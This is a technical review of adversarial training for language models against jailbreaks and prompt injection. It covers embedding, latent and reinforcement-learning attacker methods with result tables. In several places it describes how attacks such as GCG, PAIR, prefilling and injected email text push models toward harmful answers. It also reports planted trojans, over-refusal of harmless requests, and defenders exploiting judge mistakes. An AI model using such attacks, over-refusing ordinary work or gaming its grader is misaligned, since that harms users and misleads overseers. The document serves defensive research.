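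The exact weights are proportional to e^(−c₂L), which cancels the first factor in the formula and leaves only the second. The paper's convergence theorem implies that, with enough samples, the method would be the same as training on random Gaussian noise. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace c₂ in the weights with a much smaller constant, such as 0.001. An image whose loss is 5 higher than another's then gets only 0.5% less weight, so the weighting barely changes the attack.

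On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the results were as follows. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two sizes of random perturbation:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Random, 0.1 | Random, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Sampled attack, equal weights | 82.96% | 32.15% | 94.86% | 79.81% |
| Sampled attack, weighted | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

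The full method had the highest accuracy against random perturbations, beating PGD training by 3.6 points at the larger size, but its accuracy under PGD attack was 13 points lower. The ablation suggests that the sampled attack caused this drop, since accuracy under PGD was just as low with equal weights. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to the reduced weight on extreme examples.

Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable goal if the perturbations are random, as with sensor noise, but it gives little protection against someone searching for inputs that make the model fail. The FGSM-trained model withstood almost 89% of the smaller random perturbations and practically no PGD attacks.

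## What should the training attack maximize when the model is a language model?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can produce endlessly many answers, so an attack has no short list of wrong classes to aim at. Developers most want to prevent a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests from giving harmful answers to them. Provoking such an answer on purpose is called jailbreaking. Most training attacks pick one harmful reply in advance and make the model more likely to give it, which makes them targeted attacks.

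### A fixed reply and a continuous search

The model gives every possible next token a probability, so the log-probability of a whole reply is a sum:

$$\ln p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)=\sum_i \ln p_\theta(\hat y_i\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{i-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and ŷ is the fixed harmful reply. Each term is the negative cross-entropy for one token, so raising the sum is the same as lowering a classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class, repeated over the tokens of the reply.

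Searching for an attack is harder in text than in images, because an attack can raise a pixel value by 2 but can't move a word slightly towards another word. R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues, searches over real strings of tokens during training. Each adversarial example in R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

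Their alternative uses token embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before it does anything else. The attack adds a small vector δᵢ to each token's embedding E(xᵢ):

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\ln p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them, and ten steps need only ten forward and ten backward passes. The altered embeddings generally match no real tokens, so nobody could type such a prompt. Training on them only helps if the robustness carries over to real prompts.

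### The losses in CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Leaving out the weights of the terms, its outer loss is

$$\underbrace{-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\ln p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\;-\;\underbrace{\ln p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

where x + δ* is short for the perturbed embeddings and y is a safe reply, always "Sorry, I can't do that". The toward term makes this refusal more likely under attack. The away term makes the harmful reply less likely. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so the utility term trains it to keep giving helpful answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u.

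The away term has no lower limit. Lowering the harmful reply's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the loss by 6.9, as much as lowering it from near certainty to one in a thousand. In early experiments this term tended to dominate training, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made the toward and away terms almost flat below a cutoff.

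Only the away term forms a min-max problem with the attack, because the attack raises ln p(ŷ) and the away term lowers it. The toward term would require an attack that makes the refusal unlikely, and this attack isn't optimized to do that. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest computing a separate attack for the toward term but leave it for future work, partly because it would require more computation.

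Their other method, CAPO, keeps the attack and replaces the outer loss. It compares the model with its original version, p₀:

$$\Big(h-\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times those in the original model without an attack. Larger values of h raise the loss again, which keeps the model closer to the original, so CAPO doesn't use utility data.

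The tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. GCG is an attack that optimizes a string of tokens, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
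| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Robustness carries over to real text, but unevenly. CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on all three models, but PAIR succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and nearly as often on Mistral. Both methods needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

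CAPO's robustness gain depends on the attack used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Training with a one-step attack reduced it by 62.5 points, slightly more than training with a ten-step attack did. The one-step result needs more checking, because one-step training has often produced false robustness in image classifiers and GCG was the only attack used to test these models.

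The embedding attack broke every model when its limit was removed as a check for gradient masking. Feature scattering passed the same check despite its inflated scores, so passing it is weak evidence against masking. The results against GCG and PAIR are better evidence, because neither attack works in the embedding space.

### Untargeted and targeted latent attacks

Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden activations, the vectors a network computes between its layers. Researchers hoped this would expose failures that no known prompt triggers, because hidden activations represent more abstract concepts than the input does.

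Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted attack. It maximizes the model's cross-entropy on the desired text:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;-\ln p_\theta\big(y\mid H(x)+\delta\big)$$

where H(x) contains the activations at one layer. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, and planted eight trojans, keywords that make the model produce a particular nonsense string. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples while attacking layer 4 of 32, to see whether it would forget the rest.

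Latent attacks removed the trojans better than embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, training with random, embedding or latent perturbations strengthened the trojans. Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on the unwanted text and didn't test jailbreaks. They suggested targeted attacks as a next step.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took that step with an attack that pushes towards a harmful reply and away from a harmless one:

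$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;-\ln p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid H(x)+\delta\big)-\ln\Big(1-p_\theta\big(y\mid H(x)+\delta\big)\Big)$$

The outer loss swaps y and ŷ and adds a term that preserves ordinary behaviour. Because of the logarithms, −ln p(ŷ) still gives the attack a strong gradient towards the harmful reply when that reply is very unlikely. The model's away term, −ln(1 − p(ŷ)), has almost no gradient there, so it fades without a cutoff. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this form of the away term but couldn't find a setting that gave a robust and useful model, so how well it works may depend on the rest of the method.

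Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own budget, and combined this with embedding attacks. On Llama-3-8B, they compared the result with refusal training, which uses the same kinds of replies but no attack. Prefilling means that the attacker controls the start of the model's answer, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

| Training | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | MMLU |
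|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With targeted attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Training with the targeted attacks cut all three success rates to half or less of their levels under refusal training, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The absolute success rates depend heavily on the automatic grader used to classify answers as harmful. With a different grader, PAIR's success rate on the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the training methods ranked similarly.

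Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version whose attack only pushed the model away from refusing. This version lost less general performance. Its robustness was comparable or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. This is the most direct comparison of the two objectives, and it favours the targeted one.

### Why did aiming help here?

For an image classifier, any departure from the true class is an error. A language model can depart from a refusal in countless ways, and most of them are harmless. Suppose that a model has only three possible replies to a harmful request, and that two perturbations within the budget have these effects:

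| Probability of reply | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Meaningless text | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy on the refusal | 3.00 | 1.05 |

An untargeted attack chooses a perturbation that makes the model produce meaningless text, so the model learns not to do that. A targeted attack chooses one that makes the model give a harmful answer, which is the failure that matters. Prefilling and GCG both work by getting the model to begin a harmful answer, so it makes sense that training against targeted attacks would help most with them.

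In Sun and colleagues' experiments on images, targeted training helped when the defender knew roughly what the training attack should aim for. That is a reasonable assumption for language models, because developers can usually describe the behaviour they want to remove even if they can't foresee the prompt.

Results on backdoors similar to Casper and colleagues' trojans support this explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared, and trained them without the keyword. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one model, the score with the keyword present was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary preference training, and 2.5 after the same training with targeted latent attacks. These attacks had no access to the keyword but aimed at harmful text in general, while Casper and colleagues' untargeted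 attacks had no information about what the trojans would produce.

The same approach helps a model forget dangerous knowledge, with the unwanted text as the attack's target. Retraining on two examples of that text recovered on average 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning, and 59.9% after unlearning with targeted latent attacks.

### Changing the search region

Continuous attacks leave a gap when a jailbreak rewrites the whole request, because the new wording lies far from the original in the embedding space. *MIXAT* (2025), by Dékány and colleagues, addresses this by changing where the attack searches. Its inner objective is still the log-probability of a fixed harmful reply, and its outer loss has the same toward, away and utility terms as CAT. The search region is

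$$\{\,x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where R(x) is a set of paraphrases of the request. In half of the training batches, the attack starts from a paraphrase and then perturbs its embeddings. In the rest it starts from the original request, as in CAT.

Dékány and colleagues tested each model with direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak, and counted a request as broken if at least one of these succeeded. AutoAttack applies the same rule to images. Each cell below gives that worst-case success rate, followed by the share of 250 harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark that the model answered. For a fair comparison, the CAT and latent models are the ones that the team retrained:

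| Model | Original | CAT | Targeted latent | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% / 98.8% | 67.5% / 50.0% | 97.5% / 93.2% | 15.0% / 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% / 98.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 67.5% / 84.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% / 99.2% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 75.0% / 78.8% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% / 98.8% | 82.5% / 42.0% | – | 7.5% / 47.2% |

By this measure CAT gives little protection, although it does well against some individual attacks. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded against the CAT model on 7.5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 70%, which is slightly more than PAIR achieved on the original model. MixAT reduced PAIR's success to 2.5%. Both methods used the same inner objective, so most of the difference here came from the region that the attack searched.

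The retrained latent models may understate how well that method works. Sheshadri and colleagues' released Llama-3 model had a worst-case success rate of 40.0%, and Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the public code.

MixAT depends on how its attacks are combined and when they are computed. Its worst-case rate on Llama-3-8B was 25.0%, but training on paraphrases and embedding attacks separately, instead of combining them in one example, gave 37.5%. Computing all the attacks in advance on the original model raised the rate to 52.5%. Hamm and Mehra had found the same with image classifiers.

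GCG remained MixAT's main weakness, succeeding on 22.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Training on a small share of GCG examples as well reduced this to 2.5%, but increased training time from under two hours to almost 13.

### Work that leaves the attack's objective alone

Three papers from 2026 improve or explain continuous training by other means.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings during training should protect against text attacks. They study a simplified transformer that receives example points with their values and must predict the value of a new point. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters the examples, and the bound falls as the budget for embedding perturbations in training grows. This supports the idea that robustness carries over from embeddings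 to inputs. However, the attack in the theory is untargeted because it maximizes squared prediction error, so the proof doesn't cover the attacks used in practice, which target a fixed harmful reply.

The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, and it suggests that very large and very small values both harm robustness. Fu and Wang therefore add a term to CAT's outer loss that penalizes the variance of these values. They report that this balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT does in tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks.

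WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changes how training combines the losses of different examples. CAT averages them. WARDEN instead minimizes

$$\tau\,\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

plus a term that helps to set τ, where Lᵢ is the loss on attacked example i. This gives more weight to examples on which the attack did well. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 12% and 88% at τ = 1, and 45% and 55% at τ = 10. WARDEN adjusts τ during training. It does add a maximization, but over the weights of the examples, while the search for each perturbation stays the same.

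On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and adding it to CAT lowered the rate from 10.0% to about 5.7%. The gains were smaller where the original method was already strong, as on Zephyr-7B, where adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered the rate from 1.25% to 0%. These averages cover direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN (an automated search for jailbreak prompts) and GCG. They are weak evidence of worst-case robustness because they leave out PAIR, the attack that succeeded most often against CAT in Dékány and colleagues' tests.

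The last of the three papers, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reduces the computation needed for the attack. It studies language models that classify text, for example to filter content. These models have a fixed set of classes, so the attack can maximize ordinary classification loss. In latent training with eight PGD steps, the attack takes about two-thirds of the computation. The method computes the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model and then applies it to the full model.

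To build the copy, it scores each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and removes the lowest-scoring neurons. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the network's feed-forward blocks cut the computation per training step by about 20%. When this was combined with a method that trains only 0.0118% as many parameters as the model has, the reduction was 29.6%, but robustness fell by what the paper calls a moderate amount. The inner objective is again unchanged, but the attack maximizes it on a slightly different model.

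### When a likelier reply is not a more harmful one

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that a higher probability for a fixed reply need not mean that the model's full answer is more harmful. This weakness applies to all the jailbreak defences above that use a fixed reply.

The mismatch resembles the one between cross-entropy and classification error, where an attack can raise the loss without causing a mistake. The margin loss removes that mismatch for classifiers, but harm has no such formula. Harm depends on the meaning of the whole answer, so a person or another model has to judge it. The possible gap is also harder to limit, because no bound links the probability of one reply to the harm in all the others, as one does for cross-entropy and the margin.

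A model could therefore learn in training to avoid the chosen replies and still give harmful answers in other forms. The MixAT results suggest that a fixed reply can still be a useful target, since the same objective gave far better protection once the attack searched a wider region. None of these experiments trained otherwise identical models against a fixed reply and against a direct measure of harm, so how much protection is lost through the mismatch is unknown.

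### Over-refusal

A model can also lower its training loss by refusing too much. In most of this work, the harmful requests are short commands and the desired reply is a refusal, so a model may learn to refuse commands in general. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' test. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely.

Common benchmarks can hide how often a model refuses ordinary questions. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse much more often with it. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, their own CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

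The measured compliance rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of ordinary requests, but Dékány and colleagues found that the released version answered only 63.6% of the XSTest requests, which are designed to look suspicious. Compliance can fall even on simple requests. One version of WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from CAT's 6.25% to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

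Developers can partly adjust this balance after training. CAT and MixAT store what the model learns in small add-on matrices, and multiplying these by a number below 1 weakens their effect. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

Comparisons between training attacks should use models that refuse harmless requests at matching rates, just as comparisons between image classifiers should match clean accuracy. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT was both more robust than CAT and more willing to answer harmless requests, so greater caution can't explain its lead. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT refused more harmless requests than CAT did, so some of its advantage there may come from refusing more often.

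## Do attackers trained by reinforcement learning make language models harder to jailbreak?

Language models become much harder to jailbreak after training against a language model that writes attacks. It is less clear how much they gain from an attacker that keeps learning, because one model improved almost as much when trained against an attacker that had not learned to jailbreak. The gains are also smaller against some attacks that differ from the attacker's own.

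### A reward in place of a loss

In this kind of training, an attacker model rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a judge scores the result. Any harmful answer can count as a success, so the attack no longer depends on one harmful reply chosen in advance, as embedding-space attacks do. The attacker solves

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_{\,x\sim\rho_\phi(\cdot\mid s),\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(s,x,y)\big]$$

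where s is the original request, x is the version written by the attacker ρ, y is the answer of the defender π, and R is the attacker's reward. This search over the attacker's weights φ replaces the inner maximization, as it does with attacker networks for images, and the reward replaces the inner loss. In place of a perturbation budget, there is usually a rule that the new prompt must keep the intent of the old one.

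The judge's score gives no gradient with respect to the words of a prompt, so the attacker, like the strategy network in LAS-AT, is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The defender learns from its own rewards in the same way. Researchers call this self-play or co-training when both sides learn together.

### Four ways to set up the game

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles with the same weights. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, start from an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth 1 point, the defender's score is:

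| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite score, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. The attacker also receives a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Like the utility term in CAT, the harmless requests keep the defender from refusing everything.

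Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe on every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then do better by always refusing. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the answer as safe. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds when the rules forbid the defender to refuse harmless requests. But always refusing would break those rules, so the proof would need a different fallback strategy for the defender.

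AdvGame gives the attacker and defender separate weights and drops the zero-sum structure. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that an attacker in a zero-sum game can win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their game, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones, which means engaging with the topic without giving the harmful content. The attacker tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones, so its attack is targeted. The gibberish objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's actual rewards, because a harmful answer to a harmful request always earns the attacker more than gibberish does.

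AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The defender then minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

where π₀ is the original model and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. CAPO, the embedding-space method, compares a refusal with a harmful reply in the same way. The attacker uses this loss too, with pairs of prompts instead of answers.

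*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trains two separate models, updating each for ten steps at a time. Its method, AdvGRPO, uses GPT-4.1 to score how far an answer fulfils a harmful request, from 0 to 1. Training rewards the attacker for raising this score and the defender for lowering it. It also rewards the attacker for the quality of its prompts and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests.

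AdvGRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them. Suppose two attacks score 0.1 and 0.9 for harm, and 0.6 and 0.5 for prompt quality. Their totals are 0.7 and 1.4, because the gap in harm far outweighs the gap in prompt quality. Rescaling each reward's two scores to −1 and 1 first gives both attacks a total of 0, if the rewards have equal weight.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker, which OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, was trained mainly on prompt injection and less on jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, often through text in an email or web page that the model reads. GPT-Red can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward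 if the attack obeys the rules and achieves its goal, while the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its original task.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First released | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Weights | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate, with many defenders |
| Zero-sum? | Yes, apart from added rewards | No | Only for the harm score | Usually not |
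| Judge | Safety classifier | Language model comparing pairs | Language model giving scores | Programs and language models |
| Main source of variety | Changing defender, hidden reasoning | Changing defender | Changing defender | Many different defenders |

### Results before and after training

The first three methods all have results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests in disguised form, and DAN contains role-play jailbreaks. Each cell gives the rate before and after training. The first four rows show attack success, and the next two show how often the model answered harmless requests:

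| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% / 16.1% | 31.6% / 4.7% | 18.8% / 8.1% | 18.8% / 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% / 48.9% | 69.6% / 8.5% | 85.9% / 31.7% | 85.9% / 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% / 22.2% | 36.3% / 10.3% | 39.3% / 25.7% | 39.3% / 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% / 17.9% | 38.6% / 1.2% | 23.7% / 2.0% | 23.7% / 1.7% |
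| Harmless, XSTest | 94.8% / 96.0% | 82.4% / 81.2% | 95.6% / 95.6% | 95.6% / 93.6% |
| Harmless, WildJailbreak | 99.2% / 97.9% | 100.0% / 94.4% | 99.2% / 95.6% | 99.2% / 88.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.7% / 71.9% | 71.8% / 71.8% | 73.5% / 73.4% | 73.5% / 73.3% |

The same model has different starting scores because the teams used different judges, so comparisons across columns are unreliable. Within each column, attack success falls on all four tests with no real loss of knowledge.

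Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam with their own judge, and AdvGame did better on all four safety tests with Qwen. But each Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four H200 processors, while AdvGame had up to 48 hours on sixteen, so AdvGame's lead may partly come from more training.

Llama-3.1-8B lost more helpfulness. AdvGame reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered from the same dataset fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, that share rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, while the harmless WildJailbreak requests are built like jailbreaks, so the model may have learned to treat that style as a sign of harm. Self-RedTeam without its private reasoning step had the same problem on Llama, which answered 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests and 98.5% of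 those in XSTest.

The measured effect on general ability also depends on the test. Self-RedTeam left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered its score for following detailed instructions from 77.3% to 69.3%. AdvGame raised both models' scores on ArenaHard, where a judge compares answers to difficult prompts.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections succeeded against the finished model. In one hard category of direct injections, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks and GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues write that they measured excessive refusals, but they publish no figures.

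### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender. Both versions in this table also practised ordinary helpful answers, and the figures are attack success rates:

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender only | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, defender only | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
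| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play was better on WildJailbreak for every model but never on DAN. On HarmBench it was about 2 points better for two models and slightly worse for the others. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as training on static attacks, but the defender-only models appear to have trained on the original requests without rewriting. Self-play also added 50% more training examples. Its advantage may therefore come simply from training on disguised requests, which a fixed attacker could also supply.

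AdvGame has the missing control, an attacker that learns the required output format but not how to jailbreak. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-7B for this and two other changes:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
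| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A learning attacker helped on all three tests, but the defender got most of its robustness without one. The judge mattered more, as did generating the training text with a running average of recent weights. None of the published ablations tests a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so the effect of dropping the zero-sum structure is unknown.

The GPT-Red experiments suggest a larger role for training the attacker. In small controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its prompts on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on separate tests. The comparison suits the question because even a frozen attacker could adapt its prompts during a run. But it covers only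 direct prompt injection, and the results appear only as curves.

Using a stronger attacker in AdvGRPO, a 14B model instead of a 7B one, lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender from 31.7% to 21.2%. It also made the defender refuse more harmless requests from that dataset, so some of the gain may be extra caution. In a separate ablation, Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's initial training, and average attack success rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. That difference could be chance, because each version was run only three times and the standard deviation without initial training was 16.9 points.

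Starting with a strong attacker could plausibly help, though, because AdvGRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same request. If every attack fails, all attempts receive about the same score and neither model learns much. The paper didn't test a strong attacker that stays fixed during training, which would separate the effect of the attacker's strength from the effect of its ability to adapt.

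### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker can earn high rewards by repeating a single tactic, which leaves the defender unprepared for others. Liu and colleagues found that 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic when the attacker trained against a fixed defender. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Attacks were least varied without the hidden reasoning step.

Training the attacker and defender together doesn't guarantee varied attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though its defender kept changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that encourage less predictable word choices. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

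Wallace and colleagues report a similar problem, though they show no data for it. An attacker trained against only one defender became better at attacking that model but worse at attacking others. Training against many robust defenders encouraged attacks tailored to each one's weaknesses. After a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another.

AdvGRPO's results complicate this. Its strongest attacker was trained only against GPT-4.1, where it succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench requests in conversations of up to five turns. Against three models it had never attacked, it succeeded on 82.0% to 88.5%. Those models were small, however, and may have been easier to attack. An attacker trained against a single model can transfer well to weak models and still be of little use for training a strong one to resist attacks.

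### How different are the test attacks?

HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN use prompts written in advance, so they can't respond to a particular defender. Adaptive attacks are a better test. Paulus and colleagues ran three of them on HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG's are often unreadable:

| Attack | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
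|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam under PAIR and TAP disappears under GCG. AdvGame's attacker writes readable text, and its defender is most robust to attacks of that kind. Both methods still reduce GCG's success considerably, so the defenders' robustness extends beyond the attackers they trained against.

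AdvGame also gave little protection against DAN, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. In the same paper, a closely related Llama model trained with latent attacks, the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, had a DAN success rate of 0% and similar results to AdvGame on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. However, it answered only 62.0% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 88.0% for AdvGame. Training against attackers that write prompts is therefore not clearly safer than training against gradient attacks on a model's activations, but AdvGame preserved usefulness better. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with latent attacks answered only 0.4% of XSTest requests, which suggests that the method's results depend heavily on the set-up.

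Self-RedTeam training, which used only single prompts, also left Qwen2.5-7B vulnerable in longer conversations. X-Teaming, an attack that works towards a harmful request over several turns, succeeded on 88% of requests to the original model and 80% after training.

For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held out the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole datasets and the domain of agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. After correcting one grading error, the team found that it also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. But those attacks were written for earlier models, and GPT-Red had helped to train the model it was used to test. A harder test would be to train a new attacker from scratch against GPT-5.6, as Hamm and Mehra did with image classifiers.

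### Can a defender satisfy the judge without becoming safer?

The defender learns to produce answers that the judge rates as safe, but the judge can be wrong. When AdvGame's judge scored answers one at a time, rewards were higher than when it compared them in pairs, but the finished model was less safe. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit its mistakes. AdvGRPO gives the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because such answers might confuse the scorer.

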